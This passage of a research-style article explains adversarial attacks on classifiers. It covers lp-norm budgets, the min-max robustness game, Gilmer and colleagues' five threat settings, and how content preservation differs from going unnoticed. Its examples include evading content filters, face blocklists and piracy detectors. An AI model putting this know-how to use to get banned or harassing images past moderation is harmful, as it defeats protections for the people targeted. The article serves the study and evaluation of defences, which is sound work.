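# Decision-based adversarial attacks and the content-preserving threat setting

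## What an adversarial example is and how its size is usually measured

A decision-based adversarial attack is a way to make a machine learning model err when the attacker can send it inputs but sees only its final answer. For instance, someone who wants to get a banned image past a content filter may upload it, learn that the filter blocked it, then alter it and upload it again until it goes through. Most such published attacks search for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer, usually measured by the distance between pixel values. This approach comes from the wider study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err, and it suits some attackers much better than others.

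### Scores, decisions and gradients

A classifier takes an input and assigns it one label from a fixed list. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) follow a common convention and scale every value to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image are 1/255 apart.

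A neural network that sorts images into m classes first computes m unbounded numbers, the logits. The softmax function then turns these into m scores, each between 0 and 1, which add up to 1 and which users often read as probabilities. The decision is the label with the highest score:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

Here $F(x)_i$ is the score of class i for the input x. A decision carries much less information than the scores behind it. An image with scores of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" gets the same label as an image with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, although a much smaller change will usually flip the first image's label.

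The gradient lists how fast some output of the model rises as each input value rises. Attackers mostly use the gradient of the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, but an attacker can adjust the input to raise it, using the gradient to determine whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value.

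OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the effect of hiding a model's scores. If a model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the image shifts those scores slightly, and the attacker learns whether the change helped. If the model outputs only "airplane", almost no tiny change affects the output. The attacker has less information, but the model is no more robust, because it still mistakes the same images for cats.

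### A broad definition and a narrow one

The same OpenAI text contains the broad definition, that an adversarial example is any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because, in their view, what matters is that an adversary supplied the input, not any special property of the input. Under this definition, an image that a spammer draws from scratch to get past a filter is an adversarial example.

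Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model classifies correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as small worst-case perturbations of examples from the dataset, though Goodfellow later co-wrote the OpenAI text with the broad definition. Carlini and Wagner apply the narrow sense strictly. They exclude hidden voice commands (sounds that a speech recogniser transcribes as words but that people cannot understand) because these sounds do not resemble any original. The narrow sense is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with it. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), written by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, falls between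 the narrow and broad definitions. Its phrase "modified testing sample" sets no limit on the size of the change but presupposes an original.

The narrow sense became dominant after 2013. Researchers had shown attacks on spam filters by 2004, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, but in 2013 two groups independently found that they could construct adversarial examples efficiently by following gradients. One group studied classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, and looked for changes that would make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The other studied deep networks for image recognition, and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues trace the later focus on small changes to the image result. That result was surprising as a fact about neural networks because the network gave different labels to an original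 picture and an altered one that people typically could not tell apart. Many later papers kept the focus on small changes in arguments about security, where its relevance is much less obvious.

The limit on size also does some quiet work in the formal definitions. Write $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the changed input, $f$ for the classifier's label and $c$ for the true one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, list three conditions that researchers have used:

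- $f(x') \neq f(x)$: the classifier's label has changed;
- $f(x') \neq c(x')$: the classifier's label is wrong for the new input;
- $f(x') \neq c(x)$: the classifier's label differs from the true label of the original.

For an accurate classifier and a tiny change, these nearly coincide, because a tiny change hardly ever alters what a picture shows. With large changes, they can differ. Suppose an attacker paints over a cat, draws a dog in its place, and the classifier outputs "dog". The label has changed and differs from the original's true label, but the classifier is correct. Allowing only tiny changes avoids this case, but a researcher who allows large ones needs another way to establish that the true label is still the same.

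### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the attacker chose "dog" for a picture of a cat, the label "fox" counts as a failure. Some targets are easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

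Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. Targeted attacks needed somewhat larger changes than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as the resolution rose. A filter with only two outputs, "allow" and "block", has only one wrong answer for each input, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same.

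Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters.

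"Black-box" is a loose term because it covers both attackers who see a model's full list of scores and attackers who see only the predicted label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) preferred to name attacks after the information they use, such as gradients, scores or only the final decision. This is more helpful because the available information largely determines how an attacker can search for an adversarial example.

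### Measuring a change with lp norms

To say that a change is small, one needs a number for its size. Let $v$ be the list of changes, with one entry for each value in the image. The usual measures are the lp norms:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

If we brighten the first pixel of a three-pixel grey-scale image by 0.1, darken the second by 0.1 and leave the third alone, the change is $v = (0.1, -0.1, 0)$. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 0.2. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here $\sqrt{0.02}$ or about 0.141. The l-infinity norm, which is the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest single change, here 0.1. The l0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, here 2. It does not come from the formula and is not strictly a norm, although it is still called one. For colour images,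 Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once, however many of its three colour values have changed.

| Measure | What it records | Change of (0.1, −0.1, 0) | Change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed pixels | 2 | 50,176 |
| l1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.2 | about 4,722 |
| l2 | straight-line distance | about 0.141 | about 12.2 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.1 | about 0.031 |

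The last column shows how strongly most of these numbers depend on image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 8/255, the l2 norm is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by the same amount gives an l2 norm of about 1.7. Dividing the squared l2 norm by the number of values removes this effect and gives the mean square error, which is about 0.001 for both images.

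Different kinds of change can also have the same l2 norm. Turning 49 black pixels white in the larger image also gives an l2 norm of about 12.1, but produces scattered white dots instead of a faint overall texture. Budgets for different norms therefore can't be compared by their numbers alone. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six US election security experts chose by majority vote the noise levels they considered imperceptible: 16/255 for one l-infinity attack, 2 for an l2 attack and 20 for an l1 attack.

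The l-infinity norm has been especially prominent since 2014, originally for a practical reason. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change that stays below this precision at every pixel. They used a linear model to explain how such a change can still have a large effect. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the output by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the output rises by about 5.9. The effect grows in proportion to n even though the l-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues held that real networks, though not linear, are close enough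 to linear for the argument to apply. In their best-known example, a change with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image as the network encoded it, made the network label a panda a gibbon.

The limits used today are too large for the argument from precision to justify. A common limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses this limit against models that take both images and text, and reports that the change is visible on close inspection in a minority of images. lp norms are also a poor measure of what people notice.

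### The standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues examined the literature on defences and inferred a common game from well over fifty papers, many of which never stated their rules explicitly. The attacker receives a random input x with its true label y, and may add any change δ whose lp norm is at most ε. The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss L as large as possible:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

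The evaluator then reports how often the classifier f errs on the changed inputs, averaged over the distribution p from which the inputs come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x+\delta_{adv}) \neq y\right)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. Benchmarks usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus this error rate.

With access to gradients, an attacker can approximate the maximum fairly simply. The fast gradient sign method, from the 2014 paper, moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the game into a training method by choosing the parameters θ that minimise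 the loss after the attacker has maximised it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In the paper's experiments, S was an l-infinity ball, the set of all changes whose l-infinity norm is at most ε. The paper uses this ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and lists better notions of similarity as a task for future research.

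The search is only approximate, so a measured error rate can be too low. One ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) labels 75.0% of unaltered images correctly. With an l-infinity budget of 4/255, its accuracy is 56.1% against 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but 53.6% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The gap is sometimes much larger. Gilmer and colleagues note that three re-evaluations had found a total of 18 defences to be less robust than their inventors reported.

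Progress within the game has been real but slow. The best network of Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, was 46% accurate under their strongest attacks. Ten newer CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART* (2026) range from 43.21% to 70.69% at a budget of 8/255. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved.

They also explain why researchers adopted the bound. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, so researchers needed a rule to keep the picture looking the same, and an lp limit was an easy proxy. They consider resistance to changes within that limit necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats the norm bound as an assumption about the attacker and not as a full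 theory of similarity. Attacks that coax harmful text out of language models have no comparable bound, because the harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was. Rando and colleagues think this makes measurement harder. The narrow definition is also of little use for such attacks.

The formula for the standard rules allows the attacker to submit anything within ε of a given input. It does not specify what the attacker sees, since an attacker can search for the same maximum using gradients, scores or only decisions. An attacker who sees only decisions may still have to stay within a pixel budget, or may be free to submit something quite different. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five rules for what an attacker may submit, ranging from a change that nobody can detect to any input at all.

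## Five rules for what an attacker may submit

Each of the five rules specifies whether the attacker must begin from one particular input, and what a human observer or a functional test must accept in the input the attacker finally submits. Gilmer and colleagues call the input the attacker must begin from the starting point. They define it as a random draw from the data the system normally handles, so the attacker doesn't choose it. Each rule defines a threat setting, or setting for short, regardless of what the attacker can see of the model.

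| Setting | Fixed starting point? | What the submitted input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | yes | no human can tell it from the starting point | no compelling one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | yes | it keeps the content of the starting point, however visible the change | a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | no | a human would take it for a real input | a voice command inside an advertisement |
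| Content-constrained input | no | it carries a required kind of content or performs a required function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | no | nothing | unlocking a stolen phone |

The two content rules are easy to confuse. If the starting point is a picture of a particular person, a content-preserving change must leave a picture that clearly shows that person. A content constraint might only require a picture of any cat. When nobody looks at the input, its function matters instead of its appearance, so malware has to run and do its damage, whatever its code looks like. Indistinguishability is a matter of degree, since some attackers benefit from a change that people notice less often, even if they sometimes notice it.

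### Any spam, or this spam

The question about the starting point is older than the taxonomy. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes: whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only exploits the finished model, whether the attack lets harmful inputs through or makes the system unusable, and how specific the attacker's aim is. Specificity runs from "targeted" attacks, which focus on one input or a small set, to "indiscriminate" ones, which can use any harmful input that gets through. For example, someone attacking a network intrusion detector may need to get one known exploit past it, or may accept any exploit that works.

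*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same axis with a "shifty spammer", who alters email headers and swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms. In the targeted version the spammer has one particular message to deliver, while in the indiscriminate version the spammer modifies several campaigns and keeps whichever gets through. "Targeted" here means that the attacker has chosen the input, whereas in most work on image classifiers it means that the attacker has chosen which wrong label the classifier should output.

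Gilmer and colleagues credit this work for the distinction and present their own taxonomy as an extension of its branch on attacks against finished models. Their main addition is the second question, about what an observer must accept. Barreno and colleagues touch on this in the earlier paper when they note that a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less, which limits how far the spammer can usefully go. They score each outcome, so a half-legible advertisement can count as a partial success. Gilmer and colleagues chose a yes-or-no criterion for simplicity.

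The simplification also replaced a spectrum of specificity with a starting point that is either fixed or not. An attacker who has a hundred banned images and is willing to post any one of them falls in between. Suppose a filter misses one banned image in a hundred, and its misses are independent of each other. An attacker who must post one particular image has a 1% chance of succeeding without changing it. An attacker who can try all hundred has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for submitting unaltered inputs in the hope of an error. Limiting the size of changes doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker changes nothing.

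### Who sees the input

In the boxing example, someone streams a pay-per-view fight to people who have not paid for it. A statistical model compares the stream with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down the stream if the two match. The attacker can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen, as real pirates do. The viewers notice these changes, but they are collaborating with the attacker and accept any change that still lets them enjoy the fight.

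Gilmer and colleagues place a much nastier case under the same rule, in which an attacker wants to get a specific compromising image of someone past an automatic filter and onto social media. The image must clearly show that person, or it fails as harassment. The people who come across it are initially neutral, but many sites let users report a post, and a user who does so is helping to guard the system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such reporting can make it less important to defend the filter itself.

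The non-suspicious setting requires an observer who might become suspicious. In the voice assistant example, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement so that a device in someone's home unlocks a security system or buys something. The sound must seem innocent to anyone in the room. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the example assumes that a person who might become suspicious is listening and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who does not mind a spoken confirmation would have little reason to avoid a strange noise, so the input would be unconstrained. Even with a listener present, it is unclear what counts as innocent. Researchers have built attacks from both short bursts of unintelligible noise and recordings that are 99% similar to a clean original, and which of these arouses less suspicion depends on the surroundings.

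Their other example is a face blocklist. Cameras search an area for the faces of banned people, while security guards patrol it. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they check that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The banned group only needs to get one member inside, in any disguise that passes for a real and mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the same people could wear anything in front of the same cameras. The setting therefore depends on the whole deployment, not just the classifier.

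The reader of a spam message must be able to make out the advertisement but need not believe the message is ordinary mail. When spammers draw their text as a picture from scratch, there is no original from which to measure a change. Malware needs no human audience. Malware writers control the entire file and already use encrypted payloads with randomised decryption routines, which change much of the code but preserve its function. Gilmer and colleagues add the "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social media service. The troll is like the person posting the compromising image, but can try another picture when one fails.

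An example of the unconstrained setting is a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face from depth and intensity images. Nobody is watching, and the thief may hold up anything. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind on the iPhone X.

They found no compelling example of a system whose attackers must make an indistinguishable change.

### Physical limits and repeated play

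An attacker who faces a camera may present any physical object, including masks, make-up and printed items, but cannot set pixel values directly. Gilmer and colleagues treat such limits as a separate dimension, because they concern the attacker's tools rather than what an observer will accept. A physical attack can belong to any of the settings. Vassilev and colleagues describe several physical attacks, including printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. These have to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Cruder methods also work. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a 2.5 million dollar unemployment fraud.

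An attacker's bare face is a useful starting point for measuring a disguise only if the defender saw it first. A guard who has never seen it can judge only whether the face in front of them looks real, so the size of the change doesn't matter and the disguise is a case of non-suspicious input.

Whether the attacker or the defender commits first is a separate matter. Suppose the attacker commits first to a method that does not depend on the defender's model, such as adding a certain border to every image. That method fixes a distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train a new model on them. A defender who commits first is much worse off, because the model must withstand every method an attacker might think of. Most papers on defences assume that the defender commits first.

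Barreno and colleagues formalized the order of moves as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, and the attacker chooses a procedure for generating inputs, which may include querying the trained classifier. Each player then totals its losses from the classifier's decisions. In the repeated version, both players know what happened in all earlier rounds and try to keep their total loss low. Email filtering is much like this, since spammers and filters adapt to each other in turn. A site that bans an account after its first prohibited upload allows far less repetition.

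In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which defences would face repeated attacks. At the end of each week, the organisers would publish all the adversarial images attackers had submitted, and a new defence could enter only if it withstood every previously published image. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win the large prize.

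### Borderline cases

An attacker might start from a photograph of a particular cat, under the content constraint "a picture of a cat". The photographic negative preserves the content because it still shows the same cat, but nobody would mistake it for an ordinary photograph. A new photograph of a different cat looks genuine and satisfies the content constraint, but it does not preserve the image the attacker was supposed to deliver.

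| Submitted input | Preserves the content of the original? | Non-suspicious? | Meets the constraint "a cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original with noise too faint to see | yes | yes | yes |
| the original with a thick line drawn across the background | yes | no | yes |
| the negative of the original | yes | no | yes |
| a new photograph of another cat | no | yes | yes |
| a photograph of an empty beach | no | yes | no |
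| random static | no | no | no |

The unconstrained setting allows every row. For the rest, let $x$ be the starting point. Write $I(x)$ for the images that nobody can tell from $x$, $P(x)$ for those that preserve its content, $N$ for all non-suspicious images, $C$ for all images that meet the content constraint and $U$ for all images. Then:

$$I(x) \subseteq N \subseteq U, \qquad P(x) \subseteq C \subseteq U$$

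Both chains hold only if $x$ meets a condition. An image that nobody can tell from $x$ is non-suspicious only if $x$ itself looked genuine. A content-preserving change meets the content constraint only if $x$ already met it, as a photograph of a cat does here. Neither $N$ nor $C$ contains the other, because the beach belongs only to $N$ and the negative only to $C$. $P(x)$ and $N$ overlap, but neither contains the other.

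An attack that succeeds under a tight rule also counts under any looser rule that contains it, and a model that withstands everything in the larger set withstands everything in the smaller one. Gilmer and colleagues use this logic to check published evaluations. A stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one, so a defence that appears more robust against the stronger attacker probably wasn't tested thoroughly. They call this "hardness inversion" and found it, for example, in papers that report better results against attackers who know the whole model than against attackers who can only query it. Results don't carry over in this way between settings that merely overlap, so a model that handles negatives correctly may still fail on a convincing disguise.

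The borders between these rules are harder to draw for text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) change the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The meaning survives, but a reader may well suspect tampering. Suspicion also depends on context, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. What counts as content depends on the classifier's task. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

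A fake login page must look genuine to its victim and also collect the password, so it falls in the overlap of $N$ and $C$. The taxonomy has no separate name for this combination, though it is common in fraud. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for such pages, which passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimising for a minimal change.

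### What later authors did with the categories

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) adopt all five settings by name. They say researchers historically studied indistinguishable and content-preserving changes and only recently extended the work to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. They call an adversarial example "grounded" if the attacker makes it from a benign original, which corresponds to having a starting point.

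To put the settings on a common footing, they borrow the distinguisher from cryptography. This is a function $D$ that tries to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for benign ones, with abilities that match those of a human or a real detection system. If $A$ is the set of adversarial inputs and $B$ the set of benign ones, its success is the gap

$$\zeta = \left|\Pr_{x \leftarrow A}[D(x)=1] - \Pr_{x \leftarrow B}[D(x)=1]\right|$$

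If a guard flags 3% of adversarial inputs and 3% of benign ones, the gap is zero and the guard gives the defender no information. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider an exact zero too strict in practice, so they require only that the gap shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows.

The formula suits a guard much better than a collaborator. People watching a pirated match could pick out the altered stream almost every time, so the gap would be close to 1, but the attack would still succeed. To cover that case, $D$ would have to test only whether the content is gone, which would make it a test of content rather than a detector of adversarial inputs.

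Researchers in other fields have adapted the taxonomy. Morris and colleagues argue that indistinguishability has no clear counterpart in text, because two different strings can always be told apart. They instead use four constraints: preserved meaning, correct grammar, limited difference in characters, and non-suspicion. An attacker picks those that fit the situation. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, while readers of an illegally copied PDF, like the viewers of the boxing match, know that someone has altered it and do not care as long as the meaning is intact. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) likewise tests separately whether human participants still classify the text correctly and whether they suspect that someone has altered it.

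For malware, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) lists four things the designer of an attack should state: which transformations are available, which behaviour must survive, whether an analyst would find the result plausible, and whether it withstands automatic preprocessing. Preserved behaviour and plausibility correspond closely to the content-constrained and non-suspicious rules. The available transformations belong with the attacker's tools and the preprocessing with the defender's system, both of which Gilmer and colleagues kept separate from the settings.

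The meanings of these terms vary a good deal between papers. Brown and colleagues describe their attackers as "unconstrained", but an image counts in their contest only if human judges unanimously agree that it shows a bird or that it shows a bicycle. This is a content constraint, since it rules out random static. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses "unrestricted" for large, visible modifications that do not affect how people normally see the image, which is close to content preservation. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses "unconstrained" in nearly the opposite sense to Gilmer and colleagues, for an attacker who may alter every feature of an input but must stay sufficiently close to the original.

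Other surveys sort attacks by visibility alone. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, list six kinds of disturbance, including visible perturbations, physical ones and "fooling images" that people cannot recognise as anything. They call a change "indistinguishable" only if nobody can see it and it also fails to fool the model, so the term describes a failed attack. Their list also places physical and visible perturbations on the same scale as separate categories, although a sticker on a road sign is both.

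*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) divides attacks only into perceivable and non-perceivable, and argues that visible attacks are of limited use in the real world because people notice them at once and can correct them. This assumes that anyone who notices an attack wants to stop it, which is not true of the boxing audience.

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by what an observer must accept. Its account of what the attacker can do to test data and its glossary's definition of an adversarial example both assume that the attacker starts from an existing input. It describes adversarial images as often designed to be imperceptible. It places requirements on content only for other kinds of data, where altered text must keep its meaning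 and altered network traffic or programs must follow the rules of their application. The five settings do not follow this division by data type, since the pirated match, the face in disguise and the picture full of spam text are all images and each falls under a different rule.

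## Preserving the content and going unnoticed: the difference, and which one attackers need

Preserving content is different from going unnoticed, and an attacker may need either, both or neither. If someone puts a thick border around a pirated boxing match, anyone can see the change, but the content is still there. Changing one digit on an invoice may go unnoticed even though it changes the sum owed.

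### Two sets around one original

For an original $x$, the sets $I(x)$ of indistinguishable inputs and $P(x)$ of content-preserving ones both depend on an observer. Suppose an observer looks at either $x$ or a changed input $x'$ and applies some yes-or-no test $D$, such as "is the sky grainy?" People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so what matters is how far the change shifts the probability of a yes:

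$$\zeta_D(x, x') = \left|\Pr[D(x')=1] - \Pr[D(x)=1]\right|$$

Going unnoticed means that no test open to the observer $o$ shifts by more than a small tolerance $\tau$, even if the observer keeps a copy of $x$ at hand for comparison. Preserving the content involves only one test, $K$, which asks whether the input carries the content of $x$. A large enough share $c$ of the answers must be yes:

$$I_o(x) = \{x' : \zeta_D(x,x') \le \tau \text{ for every test } D \text{ open to } o\}$$

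$$P_K(x) = \{x' : \Pr[K(x')=1] \ge c\}$$

Viewers of the pirated match can easily see that the altered stream has a border, so it is outside the first set. It is in the second set because they can still recognize the fight.

The gap $\zeta$ adapts Fenaux and Kerschbaum's measure to a single pair of inputs. They also use their distinguisher in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker generates a candidate, checks it with a private test $D'$ that also receives the starting point, and discards it if it fails. The defender then applies the real test $D$ to the submitted input and passes it to the classifier only if $D$ raises no alarm. The attacker wins if the input passes $D$ and the classifier misclassifies it.

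Unlike the verbal definitions, this formulation separates the real observer, $D$, from the attacker's beliefs about the observer, $D'$. By default, $D'$ equals $D$. If an attacker wrongly believes that a guard checks only for uncovered faces, $D'$ will accept disguises that $D$ rejects. A plain distance limit cannot represent such a mistake.

In the game, the defender's $D$ receives only the submitted input, so it can't measure the distance between that input and an original. Yet in their worked example, projected gradient descent, Fenaux and Kerschbaum test whether changes are indistinguishable by setting an l-infinity limit on that distance. The limit is 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Without the original, a defender can apply only the non-suspicious rule. Indistinguishability therefore constrains an attacker only if someone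 whose judgment matters has the original or remembers it well.

### When an unnoticed change alters the content

Gilmer and colleagues describe indistinguishable changes as "axiomatically content-preserving", which would place the set of indistinguishable changes inside the set of content-preserving ones. This follows from the definitions above if the observer can answer the content question $K$. $K$ is then one of the observer's tests, so its result can shift by at most $\tau$. For example, if everyone agrees that $x$ shows Anna and $\tau$ is 1%, at least 99% of the answers for $x'$ must also be "Anna".

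The proof requires that $K$ be among the tests open to the observer. This holds for an observer with unlimited time, who can answer any question about the content that a person could answer by looking, but a hurried observer can't answer them all. Suppose a clerk has one second to approve a payment to a 20-digit account number, and an attacker has changed the fourteenth digit. The clerk can check that the form looks normal but can't read every digit, so the change goes unnoticed. The bank's computer then reads the full number and sends the money to someone else.

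A change that a person can't see can also fail to preserve the content when a machine uses that content. For example, a watermark hidden in very faint differences of brightness may be invisible however long someone looks. If the watermark is the content that matters, erasing it destroys that content without any visible change.

Viewing time also affects judgements of content. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, discusses an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who found that visible changes that fool several models can also influence people who see the image only briefly. People with unlimited time still recognise the original class. Borji notes that the effects were small and wants further controls, for instance to rule out ordinary blurring. If the effect is real, whether an image preserves its content can depend on how long the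 viewer sees it, so a researcher has to specify the observer for both rules.

Both rules must compare each image with a fixed original, because small changes can add up. Suppose an attacker morphs Anna's face into Beth's in 200 steps, and neighbouring images are indistinguishable in the sense that no test separates them by more than 1%. The share of people who answer "Anna" can then fall by at most one percentage point per step, but that is enough to take it from 100% to zero well before the last image. An attacker could exploit this against a system that compares each new photograph only with the last one it accepted.

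The original image in the morph may itself be borderline. If $c$ is 50%, an image that 50.5% of people call Anna qualifies, while a neighbouring image at 49.5% doesn't, although nobody can see the difference. This happens because the rule turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, and it matters little when the original clearly shows Anna.

### Content depends on the task

Borji proposes to drop the distance limit and require only that the true label stay the same while the classifier errs. With $g$ for the true label and $f$ for the classifier's output:

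$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x)$$

He presents this as a generalisation of the usual definition, which sets a distance limit. It covers every case of the usual definition only if no change within the limit alters the true label, which is not guaranteed. It is also looser than content preservation and closer to the content-constrained rule, since a photograph of a different cat satisfies it.

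A label records only the content that matters for one classification task. Suppose someone erases a 5-by-5-pixel spot from a 512-by-512-pixel medical scan, which changes fewer than one in ten thousand pixels. If the spot was a tumour, the scan has lost the content a doctor needs, but a label naming the body part is still correct. A radiologist comparing the two versions carefully would find the difference, while a receptionist probably would not.

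Even a border can change the content. A plain border around a film leaves the film's content intact, but a red ring around a white disc with the number 30 on it turns the disc into a speed limit sign in much of Europe.

| Change | Would a careful comparison reveal it? | Task for which the content survives | Task for which it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy crop of a group photograph | yes | recognising the person in the middle | counting the people present |
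| red border around a number on a disc | yes | reading the number | telling a speed limit from a house number |
| Anna's face morphed fully into Beth's | yes | detecting that there is a face | identifying Anna |
| small lesion erased from a scan | yes | sorting scans by body part | diagnosis |
| one digit changed in an account number | yes, if the observer reads every digit | recognising a payment form | paying the right person |

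The attacker's purpose determines what a content-preserving attack must keep. If the attacker wants to harass someone with a compromising image, cropping out the victim's face defeats that purpose. Cropping out everything except the face leaves an ordinary portrait, which a filter should allow. For the attack to succeed, the image must still show what its audience wants to see and still count as banned under the site's rules. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content, which makes this requirement harder to test than a limit on distance from the original image.

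### Do attackers need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research presented as security work should start from a plausible attacker and a system worth attacking. Such attackers often benefit from subtlety but rarely need it. The standard rules still limit the attacker to small changes, so Gilmer and colleagues think these rules lack a strong security motivation.

The first premise is fairly modest, since it requires only one sufficiently convincing example for each set of rules. The example may be a future threat, although the authors prefer threats based on existing systems. They describe their own scenarios as sketches, so their failure to find a system whose attackers need indistinguishable changes does not prove that none exists, but it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims a security benefit.

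For the second premise, they examine the examples that other papers used to justify small changes. The most common was a stop sign altered so slightly that people see nothing wrong but self-driving cars misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can also cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in storms, and shops sell shirts with road signs printed on them, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing and misleading signs anyway.

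An obvious reply is that a road crew will soon replace a missing sign, while a subtly altered one could cause trouble for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may stay in use for longer and may be easier to deny. These are real advantages, but an attacker will weigh them against their cost. Suppose an attack is worth $v$ per day, and that a subtle version costs $c_s$ and lasts $T_s$ days, while a visible version costs $c_v$ and lasts $T_v$ days. The subtle version pays better if

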